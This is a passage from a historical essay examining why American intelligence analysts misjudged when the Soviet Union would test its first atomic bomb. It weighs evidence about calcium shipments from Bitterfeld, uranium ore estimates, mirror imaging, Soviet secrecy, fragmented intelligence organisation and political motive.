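Finding out where the calcium went took longer. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had flown to Moscow for a job interview, fled to the West and described Riehl's group producing uranium in quantity at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. The British already knew that ore from Czechoslovakia was going there. Then a source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. By the end of the year Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, had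 analyzed samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for American reactors.

Nearly all of this account comes from Lowenhaupt's two articles, and Steury notes that the papers behind them are not available. Lowenhaupt wrote at least two decades after the events. But he was describing his own office's failure, so he had little reason to make the evidence look better than it was.

### What the calcium could have made

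Two calcium atoms free one uranium atom. A uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium.

It is not certain which uranium compound Riehl's factory used. The Germans had reduced uranium oxide during the war, and in 1967 Lowenhaupt assumed that Elektrostal had done the same. But Spedding had told the Americans that calcium always produced poor metal from oxide and excellent metal from fluoride. Hans Kerschbaum, a German who had talked to Riehl at Elektrostal and came home in early 1949, thought that Riehl was using fluoride. Perhaps the Soviets started with oxide and switched to fluoride later. The choice doesn't affect the arithmetic, since uranium dioxide and uranium tetrafluoride both take two calcium atoms per uranium atom.

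The table follows the calcium through to plutonium. The reactor and plutonium figures are those that Lowenhaupt gives from the American estimate of mid-1949.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled calcium ordered | 30 tons a month | Engineers from Bitterfeld |
| Uranium metal with no losses | 89 tons a month | 80 parts of calcium by weight free 238 of uranium |
| Uranium metal the analysts expected | up to 60 tons a month, or 720 a year | Allowance for losses |
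| Needs of two 250-megawatt reactors in their first year | 700 tons | 200 tons to fill them and 500 to keep them supplied |
| Plutonium from 500 tons of used uranium | 100 to 200 kilograms a year | 200 to 400 grams a ton |
| Bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki | about 16 to 33 a year | About 6 kilograms each |

The Soviet order therefore matched the needs of two reactors like those at Hanford almost exactly, and the analysts saw this.

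### The estimate of 1 June 1947

In their summary of 1 June 1947, the analysts inferred from the calcium that there were two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they believed that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, and wrote that a project that large "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". They added that the programme was not going well, and that the Soviets seemed to have made too little metal for anything bigger than a very small pilot reactor. They used that reactor as the starting point for their worst case, a bomb in January 1950.

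By the analysts' own figures, the two reactors had enough uranium to run for almost five years. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, bringing the total to roughly 2,640 tons. Filling the reactors would have taken 200 tons, and running them would have used 500 tons a year. Presumably the analysts meant that nobody would build two such plants if they could expect only five years' fuel.

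Steury and Burr are too harsh on ORE's handling of Bitterfeld. Steury finds it incredible that ORE paid the plant so little attention, and Burr says that it failed to consider the evidence, but the analysts took the Soviet specifications to Union Carbide, whose experts worked out how well such a plant would perform. They also measured the buildings from wartime aerial photographs. By 1948 a British agent at the works was sending lists of the shipments, box by box. The British and Americans seem to have taken the evidence seriously, since they prepared to poison the calcium in a scheme called Operation Spanner. The agent was to add boron rich in the isotope that absorbs neutrons, so that uranium made with the calcium would not work in a reactor. The Americans had already handed over the boron when Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year. The agent grew afraid of being caught, and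 the plan was never carried out.

The analysts did dismiss the quantity implied by the calcium evidence. By mid-1949 they estimated that the Soviets had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Their ore estimate allowed 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. They relied on the ore estimate and assumed one Hanford-type reactor or one heavy-water reactor, instead of two Hanford-type reactors.

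Lowenhaupt later realised that the analysts had also misread two clues in the Bitterfeld papers that had nothing to do with the amount of ore. One was that the Soviets wanted calcium with less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. A heavy-water reactor can tolerate more than that, so the specification suggested a graphite reactor. The analysts missed this through mirror imaging. They assumed that the Soviets, like the Americans, would use equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor.

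The other clue was the date when the Soviets changed the purity limits they sent to Bitterfeld. The limits they sent in November 1946 were based on theory alone. Those they sent in February 1947 were more realistic because their first experimental reactor had started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. The analysts attributed the change to smaller experiments and guessed that the first pilot reactor started in mid- to late 1947, at least six months too late. Lowenhaupt says that this guess was crucial to the estimate of the earliest date the Soviets could have a bomb.

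### Whether the ore figure explains the date

At the rates the analysts used, the plutonium for one bomb comes from 15 to 30 tons of used uranium, but a country must first fill a reactor, and one Hanford reactor held about 100 tons. The analysts believed that the Soviets already had enough uranium in June 1947 to fill such a reactor four times.

The CIA learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor was smaller, with a power of 100 megawatts. At the same rates, such a reactor would use about 100 tons of uranium and make 20 to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. Even the ore in the low estimate would have supplied it for more than twenty years. An analyst could therefore have accepted the ore estimate and still forecast a bomb in 1949.

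The CIA kept its most probable date for the first Soviet bomb even when its estimate of Soviet uranium ore changed. In July 1948, after talks with geologists, further reading and reports from the field, it raised its estimates of Soviet reserves and of the number of future bombs. Its earliest possible date was now earlier than it had been in December, perhaps partly for this reason, but it still thought mid-1953 most likely. On 24 August 1949 its analysts left both dates unchanged, though they reported that the Soviets were developing "various means" of using low-grade ore, on a scale the analysts could not estimate.

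In July 1948 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also based its forecast mainly on a shortage of uranium, according to Steury. Yet it expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years earlier than the date in the CIA's forecast from the same month.

The false premise explains why the Americans expected so few bombs and why they cut their estimate from two reactors to one. It may also have affected the predicted date indirectly, since people who believe a project is short of its main material tend to read other signs as evidence of slow progress. That is a much weaker claim than saying the ore figure produced the date.

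### Machle's memorandum

On 29 September 1949, Willard Machle complained of the failure of "conventional intelligence". He had in mind the estimates of uranium ore available inside the Soviet Union, which he said were "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning". Steury reads this as a criticism of the analysts, not of those who collected the evidence. That reading fits Bitterfeld, where the collectors had done very well. But Machle was then trying to put his own office at the centre of scientific intelligence, which gave him reason to find fault with the older methods.

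He was also describing the smaller part of the supply. According to the State Department note on the July 1949 estimate, the analysts put Soviet production of uranium oxide at 570 to 850 tons a year, with 470 to 700 tons of that coming from outside the country, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. They knew about these mines and had agreed with the British on how fast they were being mined. But they wrongly expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year and the Czechoslovak ones by 1957. They expected all the mines the Soviets were then working to yield only about 2,500 tons of metal in total.

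Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises a later intelligence estimate that the Soviets had obtained about 130,000 metric tons of uranium by the end of 1960 and were still getting more from mines at home and in their satellite states. This is about fifty times the total that analysts had credited them with in 1947. Much of it must have come from mines that the Soviets found or opened later, which the analysts could not have counted in the 1940s. But a geological survey covers only deposits already found, and the Soviets had just begun to look seriously.

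### Hubris or contempt

Steury suggests that the analysts kept relying on the ore figure because most of them were scientists, used to hard data and perhaps uncomfortable with softer evidence from spies. This explanation does not fit very well. The section that moved from the Manhattan Project to the CIA also included engineers and men trained in counter-intelligence, and it had been working from intercepted letters since 1946. The reports from Bitterfeld were also hard data, consisting of shipping lists, purity limits and laboratory results.

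American intelligence also made little use of the sources scientists prefer. Time reported that two researchers from RAND, a think tank that worked for the air force, later found ample proof of Soviet competence in nuclear physics in Russian journals "lying almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress". In the Texas National Security Review, Rovner and Gallagher argue that the government suffered from having too few outside scientists. That is hard to reconcile with Steury's suggestion, though the CIA did consult outsiders on uranium, and the geologists helped persuade it to raise its figure in 1948.

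Steury also thinks the analysts should have been more impressed by the German specialists in Soviet hands, because he believes the physicist Werner Heisenberg had nearly built a bomb for Germany by the end of the war. The article he cites does not support this. Lowenhaupt wrote there that the Germans were just short of a chain reaction in a heavy-water reactor. The Americans had achieved a chain reaction, using graphite, in December 1942, more than two and a half years before they had a bomb. The analysts were still wrong to think that a lack of ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets gained from the Germans.

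Lowenhaupt's charge of hubris is closer to a charge of contempt than Steury's explanation is. He complained that his colleagues never considered that the Soviets might be planning "in the light of full engineering information", or that the American ore estimate might be too low. The calcium order meant that either the ore estimate was wrong or the Soviets were preparing to make uranium metal for reactors they could not keep fuelled. The analysts accepted the second possibility, apparently without asking why the Soviets would do something so foolish. If DuPont had placed the same order, they would surely have assumed that it knew where its ore was coming from.

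That is the closest the CIA's own papers come to showing the condescension error, and it is still an inference. People also defend their own measurements against rivals they respect. American intelligence had assumed that Japan was short of raw materials while admiring its physicists, and the British also assumed a Soviet ore shortage but forecast an earlier bomb. If a low opinion of Soviet planners did help keep the ore figure in use, it distorted the analysts' count of future bombs more than their date for the first one.

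## The view that America's own timetable misled the analysts

The CIA's analysts had to estimate a date from fragmentary evidence, and the only bomb project they knew from beginning to end was America's. In October 1946, when ORE gave its range of 1950 to 1953, its analysts listed "our own past experience" among the things they had relied on. Steury thinks this helped to mislead them, because they used American experience as a framework for the Soviet evidence and stretched that evidence to fit. He concludes that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline for Soviet nuclear development".

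The dates suggest that America's own timetable did not mislead the analysts. The Americans took 957 days to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test, and the Soviets took 978. An analyst who applied the American timetable from the day the first Soviet reactor started would have predicted the first Soviet test, Joe-1, to within a month.

### Like us, or less than us

Mirror imaging means filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do in its place. Richards Heuer gives this standard definition in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Wikipedia's *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* similarly defines it as assuming that the people one studies think as one does. Heuer's examples concern motives. In 1977, for instance,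 many American intelligence officers dismissed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa because they thought the country had no enemy it could usefully bomb.

ORE's analysts took it for granted that Stalin wanted a bomb, and they borrowed the timetable for building it from the American case. Calling that mirror imaging stretches Heuer's definition, but the stretch seems reasonable, since in both cases people fill a gap with their own example. Borrowing a timetable is still less foolish than borrowing a motive, as Americans would do if they tried to find out what a South African general wants by asking what they would want. Uranium behaves the same way in both countries, so Americans can learn something about how long a Soviet reactor will take from how long their own took.

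Mirror imaging assumes that the rival is like us, and the condescension error assumes that the rival is less than us. A simple formula shows how each affects a forecast:

*rival's finishing date = starting date + own duration × handicap factor*

Suppose our side took 30 months to do a job that a rival starts today. A forecaster who uses a handicap factor of 1 expects the rival to take 30 months too, which is pure mirror imaging. A factor of 2 gives five years. A forecaster who looks down on the rival will choose a factor above 1, but a high factor does not prove contempt. An analyst could respect Soviet physicists and still expect them to take longer, because the Soviet Union had poor ore and had just fought a ruinous war on its own soil. A forecaster makes the condescension error by basing the factor on a low opinion of the people instead of on evidence about their programme.

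The factor can also be below 1, if the rival is faster than we were. Analysts miss this possibility if they mirror-image and expect the rival to match our pace, or if they condescend and expect it to be slower.

### The warning from Los Alamos

Within weeks of Hiroshima, some of the people who built the American bomb had argued that another country would need less time than the United States had. In a memorandum dated 7 September 1945, which Houghton found in the Manhattan Project's records, some 300 scientists at Los Alamos advised against using American experience to judge how fast the Soviet Union or anyone else would progress. The United States had needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission, they wrote, but the bombs dropped on Japan had since shown everybody that such a weapon could be built, and another country could skip much of the slow laboratory work. They thought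 it "highly probable" that a country such as the Soviet Union would have the bomb "within a few years". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the memorandum to Washington in October.

The scientists were right about the six and a half years as a whole. The Soviets tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, although they had also done some work during the war. But the argument applies mainly to the early part of a project, when nobody knows whether it will succeed. A government that knows a bomb is possible can commit to building reactors sooner, but it still has to build them, run them for months and extract the plutonium. The scientists' warning therefore applies less to the period between a first reactor and a first bomb, which is the period ORE's analysts used.

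### How the analysts arrived at January 1950

The first American reactor started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first atomic test followed 957 days later, on 16 July 1945. The analysts' worst case of 1 June 1947 assumed that the Soviets had a reactor no bigger than the one in Chicago and would match the American pace "from this date". Adding 957 days to 1 June 1947 gives 13 January 1950, and the analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". The surviving quotations from the summary don't show this calculation, but it is hard to see where else the date could have come from.

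Even on the analysts' own evidence, the Soviets could have had a bomb sooner than this worst case allowed. The analysts had accepted that the Soviets might have enough metal for a very small reactor. If so, the reactor could already have been running for months, but the analysts counted from the date of their summary. They also assumed that the Soviets could at best match the American pace. A true worst case should have allowed for an earlier start and a faster pace.

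Lobner, in *75th Anniversary of the Kurchatov Institute*, confirms that the Soviet F-1 reactor in Moscow had in fact first sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, 158 days before the summary. Adding the 957 days the Americans took to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before Joe-1.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the official forecasts. For each forecast date, it shows when the first Soviet reactor would have had to start if the Soviets worked at the American pace, and the handicap factor implied by counting from 1 June 1947.

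| Date of the bomb | When analysts gave it | First reactor needed, at the American pace | Handicap factor, counting from 1 June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1950 (worst case) | June 1947 | June 1947 | 1.0 |
| 1951 ("almost certain" not before) | December 1947 | May 1948 | 1.4 |
| Mid-1950 (earliest possible) | July 1948 | November 1947 | 1.2 |
| Mid-1953 (most probable) | July 1948 | November 1950 | 2.3 |
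| 29 August 1949 (actual test) | | January 1947 | 0.9 |

The analysts seem to have copied the American timetable again when they set mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. If the Soviets took as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a bomb, that date implies a first reactor in November 1947, and the analysts did come to believe that the first Soviet pilot reactor had started in the middle or later part of that year. If they reached the date this way, they placed the reactor's start about eleven months too late, which accounts for all of their ten-month error.

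The analysts cannot have arrived at mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb just by copying the American timetable. At the American pace, that date would mean the Soviets would not start their first small reactor until November 1950, more than two years after the CIA sent the forecast to Truman. The analysts must have assumed that the Soviets would take more than twice as long as the Americans had. The forecast was 46 months too late. The late starting date explains between five and eleven of those months, depending on which start the analysts had in mind, and the slower pace they assumed explains the rest.

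If the analysts had relied only on American experience, they would have given 1950 as the date for the Soviet bomb. They reached 1953, the date people remember, by adding something to that experience. Houghton writes that many American estimates of the Soviet project rested "solely on the American and German experiences", which is nearly the reverse of the truth for the 1953 date.

### The American pace as a minimum

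Lowenhaupt's account suggests that the analysts added an allowance for delays to their estimates. The section that moved from the Manhattan Project to the CIA had an army engineer in charge and several more on its staff, which he says shaped its method. Engineering officers, he writes, lay out the tasks in a job "to find out how long they will take at a minimum", and then consider how far the work is likely to slip.

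This view fits the forecasts well. The analysts took the time the American project had needed as the minimum, which gave them the earliest possible date, and then allowed for delays to get the most probable date. That is a sensible way to plan a bridge, because engineers know the minimum from many other bridges, but in 1947 only one bomb project had been finished. The CIA told Truman in 1948 that it also relied on British and Canadian experience, but neither country had tested a bomb, so the analysts still had only one example of how long it took to get from a reactor to an explosion.

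The analysts had some reason to treat the American timetable as the fastest possible. The United States had worked under the pressure of war, with more money and industry than any other country could have found. But the Americans had also been first and had to prove each step as they went, while the Soviets knew that the bomb worked and had help from spies and published reports. Once the analysts had taken the American time as the minimum, they could move the forecast later to allow for Soviet delays, but they had no way to account for anything that might speed the Soviets up.

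The surviving papers don't explain why the analysts allowed for so much slippage. Their factor of 2.3 is close to the 1.8 to 2.2 implied by Carpenter's 1945 estimate that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a plant that DuPont had built in 27 months. The analysts may have been thinking of skilled labour, as Carpenter was, or of uranium, export controls, or the report that Stalin was unhappy with the lack of progress. Some of these are reasonable grounds for expecting delay. A low opinion of Soviet workers may also have contributed to the figure, but nobody can now separate its effect from the others.

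Heuer advises analysts to ask how much their conclusion would change if each of their main assumptions were wrong. In this case, moving the starting date by a month moves the forecast by a month. Raising the handicap factor from 1 to 1.1 moves it by three months, and raising it to 2 moves it by more than two and a half years. The factor was the assumption that most needed defending, but the analysts never stated it. The CIA's memorandum to Truman gives the two dates without explaining the three years between them.

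### Why the analysts became more confident

By July 1948 the analysts were naming a probable date for the first Soviet bomb, seven months after saying they could not. Yet CIA Director Hillenkoetter told Truman that what they had learned in between added only "somewhat to our knowledge of the scope and details" of the Soviet project.

An experiment that Heuer describes may help to explain their new confidence. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse's past form and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to have. They then used each of these sets to predict the results of 40 past races, with the names removed. On average their predictions were no better with 40 facts than with 5. Three handicappers did worse, two did better and three stayed the same, but all eight became steadily more confident as they were given more facts.

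Heuer's explanation is that people judge by a few main factors, and that further detail doesn't change how they combine those factors. The details that reached ORE in 1948 likewise added to what the analysts knew about the Soviet project but gave them no new way to estimate from its progress when it would produce a bomb. They still relied on the American timetable and their own guess about delays. Betting on horses is admittedly very different from atomic intelligence. The analysts had also learned that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought, but that should have moved the estimated date earlier, if at all.

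### Whether the close match was luck

A difference of three weeks in 32 months is suspiciously small. Two countries with different industries, one at war and the other recovering from war, would not normally take almost the same time to finish such a large job.

The stages of the work suggest that luck did play a part. The first large American reactor, at Hanford, started up in September 1944, about 22 months after the Chicago reactor, and the first American bomb test followed about ten months later. According to Wikipedia, the first Soviet production reactor began operating in mid-1948, about 18 months after F-1, and the Soviets separated their first plutonium metal in mid-1949. Their test came about 14 months after the production reactor started. The Soviets therefore took about four months less than the Americans to get a large reactor running, and about four months more to get from there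 to a bomb. An analyst who copied the American timetable stage by stage would have got the total right only because the errors in the two stages cancelled out.

The result also depends on the starting date. Time's *Science* dates the American project from the autumn of 1939, when President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and says that the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up its own in April 1940. The German invasion stopped Soviet nuclear research in June 1941. The research resumed on a laboratory scale after the battle of Stalingrad ended in early 1943. The table compares the two countries from several of these dates.

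| American clock starts | Soviet clock starts | American years to first test | Soviet years to first test | Handicap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, about January 1939 | The same | 6.5 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Uranium committee, autumn 1939 | Uranium committee, April 1940 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| Uranium committee, autumn 1939 | Return to atomic research, early 1943 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
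| Uranium committee, autumn 1939 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| First reactor, December 1942 | First reactor, December 1946 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The Soviets look slower if their work on the bomb is dated from 1939 rather than from Hiroshima. The *New York Times* chose the earlier date the day after Truman announced the Soviet test. According to Houghton, the *Times* blamed the bad forecast on the "incorrect assumption" that the Soviets knew nothing about the bomb's possibilities before Hiroshima. The paper found it more reasonable to suppose that they had been working in secret since January 1939 and had taken ten years. Houghton sees this as a way of preserving the belief that the Soviet Union was backward.

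The newspaper had a point, though, because the Soviets had worked on the problem for much of the war. Time later blamed the astonishment of 1949 on a general belief that they had started only after the war. But this belief cannot have made ORE's worst-case estimate wrong, because the analysts counted from the first reactor, and the years of research before it did not affect the calculation.

ORE's analysts chose the reactor-to-bomb comparison in June 1947, more than two years before anyone could know the result, which is the best answer to the suspicion that someone picked it because it happens to work. They also had good reasons for choosing it. A working reactor shows that a country has enough pure uranium and a suitable moderator and understands the physics, so two countries with their first reactors running are at roughly the same point, however they got there. The match to within three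 weeks was lucky. A match to within six months or a year would have been less surprising, and still far better than the official forecast of mid-1953.

The analysts might have noticed the gap in their worst case by using another of Heuer's techniques, which is to assume that an unexpected event has already happened and work backwards to what must have come before it. At the American pace, a bomb in August 1949 would have required a small reactor running by mid-January 1947. The analysts had accepted that the Soviets might have the metal for one, and they misread the new purity limits that reached Bitterfeld in February 1947, which were a sign of such a reactor.

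## The view that secrecy, weak organisation and motive caused the error

American analysts dated the start of the first Soviet reactor at least six months too late. An informant at the Moscow laboratory could have corrected them, but Steury's account of their evidence includes no American agent inside the Soviet Union. Soviet secrecy may have prevented anyone from learning what was happening there, whatever they thought of Soviet scientists. Or the American government may have broken up the organisation that might have found out, or officials may have preferred not to know.

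Houghton defends the organisational explanation in *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), which grew out of his dissertation. All three reviewers in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues reject this explanation and offer the other two instead.

### A country closed to spies

Timothy McDonnell, a nuclear policy analyst and one of the reviewers, thinks the German and Soviet cases differ mainly in access. The Americans were confident that Germany was not building a bomb only after their armies had reached its laboratories and scientists. They had no such access in the Soviet Union, which McDonnell calls "an immensely tough target". Gallagher agrees that a second Alsos mission could not have questioned physicists behind the Iron Curtain. A spy would also have needed to understand the work, and McDonnell cites Goudsmit of the Alsos mission, who remarked that even detective novels seldom have a Mata Hari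 with a doctorate in physics.

Most of what the Americans learned came from Germans on the edges of the project. The physicist Adolf Krebs, and then four more Germans, returned from job interviews in the Soviet Union and reached the West. The MVD, the security ministry that ran the nuclear plants, then tightened its rules, which left the analysts with the letters the Germans sent home. In 1946 the analysts identified Riehl's team because its members all gave the same Moscow post office box. They did not find the biophysicist Hans Born until 1951, when a colleague's letter revealed that he was in the Soviet Union. Letters like these showed where people were, but Steury says they gave no direct information about progress on the bomb.

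Houghton complains that historians have treated Soviet secrecy as unbeatable. He has a point, because the Americans hardly tested it. In September 1945 William Puleston, a former head of naval intelligence, proposed sending young American scientists, perhaps of White Russian descent, to live in the Soviet Union for years and win the trust of its physicists. The plan would probably have ended badly under Stalin. But Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, reported after Joe-1 that the agency's spying branch had not planned scientific operations properly and had refused to let analysts who understood the subject guide its agents.

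Secrecy kept the analysts ignorant, but ignorance should have led them to give a wide range of dates. ORE's first forecast, 1950 to 1953, suggests that they knew they were guessing. According to the CIA's field reports in March 1948, no useful Soviet science was coming out at all, yet four months later the analysts settled on mid-1953. In January 1949 the agency kept that date on the grounds that "the available information does not allow a reappraisal of previous estimates", although the lack of information was a better reason to doubt the date.

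McDonnell could reply that secrecy makes analysts predict too late a date, because those who count only the progress they can see will think a project is further behind than it is. But analysts can allow for concealment, and the Americans had done so with Germany. According to Rovner, Groves and his colleagues took the lack of evidence for a German bomb as a sign of good German security. When German scientists published on subjects that the United States censored, the Americans assumed that the Nazis were trying to look careless.

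The analysts interpreted Soviet silence in the opposite way to German silence. In July 1949 they counted the lack of even a rumour about pure graphite as evidence against a Soviet graphite reactor, though they did not rule one out. Both countries were secretive, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. The war might explain it, since missing a German bomb could have been catastrophic. In July 1948 the British faced the same Soviet secrecy as the CIA but expected a bomb two and a half years sooner.

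### An intelligence system in pieces

Houghton thinks the Americans dismantled a system that worked. In 1943 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, orally gave Groves control of all atomic intelligence. The army, the navy and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime spy agency, promised to send him whatever they had.

Truman abolished the OSS on 20 September 1945. The State Department took its researchers and the War Department took its spies. The spies' new chief expected their unit to shrink from 9,058 people in October to 1,913 by December. In January 1946 Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group, which later became the CIA. The group had to borrow its staff and money from other departments.

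Groves kept a few atomic analysts, who depended on those agencies for information. In the summer of 1946 he tried to move them to the new group. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that was taking over the Manhattan Project, wanted them too, and Truman put off deciding. They reached ORE in March 1947, under a deal that let the commission keep the information in their files on uranium deposits, a subject their forecasts would soon rely on. The CIA moved them twice more, to its spying branch in March 1948 and to its new Office of Scientific Intelligence in January 1949.

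No agency was in charge of scientific intelligence either. Under a directive of January 1947, the State Department was responsible for political intelligence and the War Department for military intelligence, but each agency was to collect scientific intelligence according to its own needs. Houghton reports that the Atomic Energy Commission formed its own intelligence division, which did not pass on information even when the CIA asked for it.

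The CIA could not compel other departments to cooperate. The State Department's official history notes that the 1947 law creating the agency did not mention the old advisory board of departmental intelligence chiefs. By December the chiefs had a new board, which Houghton thinks gave them a veto in practice. Wallace Brode, the chemist who ran ORE's science branch, struggled even to recruit staff and resigned in October 1948.

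On 1 January 1949 three outsiders, Allen Dulles, William Jackson and Mathias Correa, gave the National Security Council their report on the CIA. They found that the agency had become "just one more intelligence agency" competing with the others, and that in science there was "no recognized procedure for arriving at authoritative intelligence estimates". The report is good evidence for Houghton's view because they wrote it eight months before Joe-1, and so were not making excuses for a failure.

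The three outsiders held the CIA's director responsible. Darling (1953), in *The Central Intelligence Agency*, a history written for the agency, criticised them heavily and instead blamed the State Department, the FBI and the heads of military intelligence. On both accounts, the agencies did not work together.

ORE was also occupied with other subjects. Steury counts about 80 estimates that it wrote between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its only judgment on the bomb in that series was the paragraph of October 1946. The CIA's collection of its Truman-era papers includes ORE estimates from 1948 on Soviet restrictions in Berlin and the break-up of the colonial empires. ORE's main message in these years was that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, and Steury suspects that this made the bomb seem less urgent.

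His count makes the neglect look worse than it was, because the atomic analysts gave their dates in separate memoranda, and from the end of 1947 an interagency committee reported on the Soviet project twice a year. But because ORE kept the bomb out of its general estimates, its specialists on the Soviet economy and politics perhaps had little chance to question the date. They might not have helped much, since one intelligence officer reported in January 1948 that the head of ORE's Russian division relied on a few short visits to Russia for his expertise.

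Better organisation would have improved the forecast only if someone in the government already had better information. Rovner says that Houghton's own evidence shows nobody did, so a strong central office would have collected the same mistaken beliefs and given them more authority. Rovner slightly overstates the case, because Machle complained that the CIA's spying branch kept useful intelligence from his analysts because of a "fallacious" idea of security, which implies that some existed. However, Machle was defending his own office, and he did not say what the information was or whether it was relevant to the date.

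Groves would have been the obvious candidate to head a central office, and his forecasts were among the most pessimistic about Soviet progress. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the agencies' date of 1953 with Groves's twenty years and Truman's "never". The disorganised agencies were closest to the actual date of 1949. Gallagher expects a tightly run organisation to share the biases of whoever runs it. Houghton can answer that Groves gave up his belief in a German bomb as soon as Alsos captured the papers at Strasbourg, but Groves could not send soldiers to capture Soviet papers.

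The detection of Joe-1 fits the thesis better. In 1947 Eisenhower made one service responsible for detecting atomic explosions, and it succeeded two years later despite constant fights over money. Detection needed no access to Soviet territory, because the wind carried the debris out.

### Wishing for a long monopoly

Gallagher, who directs a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, looks at what officials stood to gain from predicting a late date for the Soviet bomb. In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer supplying most of the ideas, proposed that an international scientific body should enrich the world's uranium and do all other dangerous atomic work, while countries ran only their own power stations. Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the United Nations, added conditions that Gallagher thinks guaranteed a Soviet refusal.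 Baruch believed that the United States would find an "antidote" to atomic weapons before the Soviets had any.

Whether refusing a treaty looked sensible or reckless depended on whether the American monopoly would last twenty years or four. Gallagher therefore suggests that people like Groves "manufactured and maintained" the belief in slow Soviet progress and kept dissenting scientists away from policy. Rovner puts less weight on motive but also thinks the loss of outside scientists did more harm than the loss of central control.

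Scientists left government, and many found it hard to return. Houghton cites a 1949 *New York Times* report that 20,000 to 50,000 scientists, engineers and technicians were waiting for security clearance. In September 1948 Truman warned that "reckless or unfair attacks" could drive scientists out of government. But many had left for ordinary reasons, such as better pay in industry or the freedom to publish.

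Some of these scientists still advised the government. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi sat on the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, and the commission had a seat on the body that wrote the estimates of the Soviet programme. It is unclear whether anyone asked them when the Soviets would have a bomb. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance only in 1954, too late to affect the forecast.

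The timing does not fit Gallagher's theory. Officials had the most reason to want a late date during the 1946 negotiations, yet ORE gave a range starting in 1950 that October. Baruch forced the final vote in December, and the analysts moved towards 1953 over the following year and a half, when there was little left to negotiate.

Some of the same people also had reasons to want an early date. Baruch hoped the vote would alert the public to danger and build support for military preparedness, but a Soviet bomb seven years away was unlikely to alarm many people. By July 1949 Truman had ordered a study of speeding up American bomb production, and a forecast of mid-1953 did little to justify faster production. Gordin notes that choices about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation all depended on how long the monopoly would last. So almost anyone with a policy to promote had a reason to favour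 a particular date, including the scientists who wanted international control, because a short monopoly would have helped their case.

Motive is also hard to separate from sincere belief in individual cases. Vannevar Bush pressed for international control in 1945, yet in 1949 he still told readers that the Soviets were years behind. Groves, according to Gallagher, joined the rest of the Acheson–Lilienthal committee in recommending its plan. Truman still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb in 1953, when he was out of office and had no monopoly left to protect, so he probably believed what he said.

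Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes senior officials who argued against relying on a long American monopoly. One was Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted a detection system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor" when the CIA's analysts did not expect a test soon. This is evidence against the motive explanation, because people determined to believe in a long monopoly would not usually pay for equipment that could show it had ended.

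Gallagher's case would be much stronger with certain documents, ideally a draft estimate giving an early date and an official's order to change it. A letter dropping a scientific adviser because of a forecast, rather than politics, would also help, as would private forecasts consistently earlier than the same person's public ones. The nearest example is Groves, whose shortest private forecast in September 1945 was far earlier than the one he gave senators two months later. But he attached different conditions to the two figures, so the gap does not prove that he was misleading anyone. Gallagher's evidence is mostly about diplomacy and the treatment of scientists, with little about how the CIA's analysts chose their dates.

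### What the analysts did with good evidence

These explanations imply different things about what would have happened when strong evidence of Soviet progress did turn up.

| Main cause of the error | What would have happened to good evidence |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Little would have come out, but analysts would have changed their forecast to fit what did |
| Weak organisation | It would have stayed in some other office |
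| Motive | Officials would have resisted it or told analysts to play it down |
| Contempt | Analysts would have explained away signs of Soviet competence and believed signs of Soviet trouble |

The calcium from Bitterfeld is the best test of this view, because Soviet secrecy had failed to hide it and the right analysts had the evidence by early 1947. They had outside experts check it, yet they kept their low estimate of Soviet uranium. Secrecy and poor organisation therefore explain very little here, and nothing in Lowenhaupt's account points to orders from above.

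The Americans had also discounted good evidence about Germany, a country whose science they admired. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding a bomb project, and Rovner says the Americans undervalued this evidence because they had no direct access to the source. Their discounting of evidence about the Soviet Union therefore does not prove that they held the Soviets in contempt.

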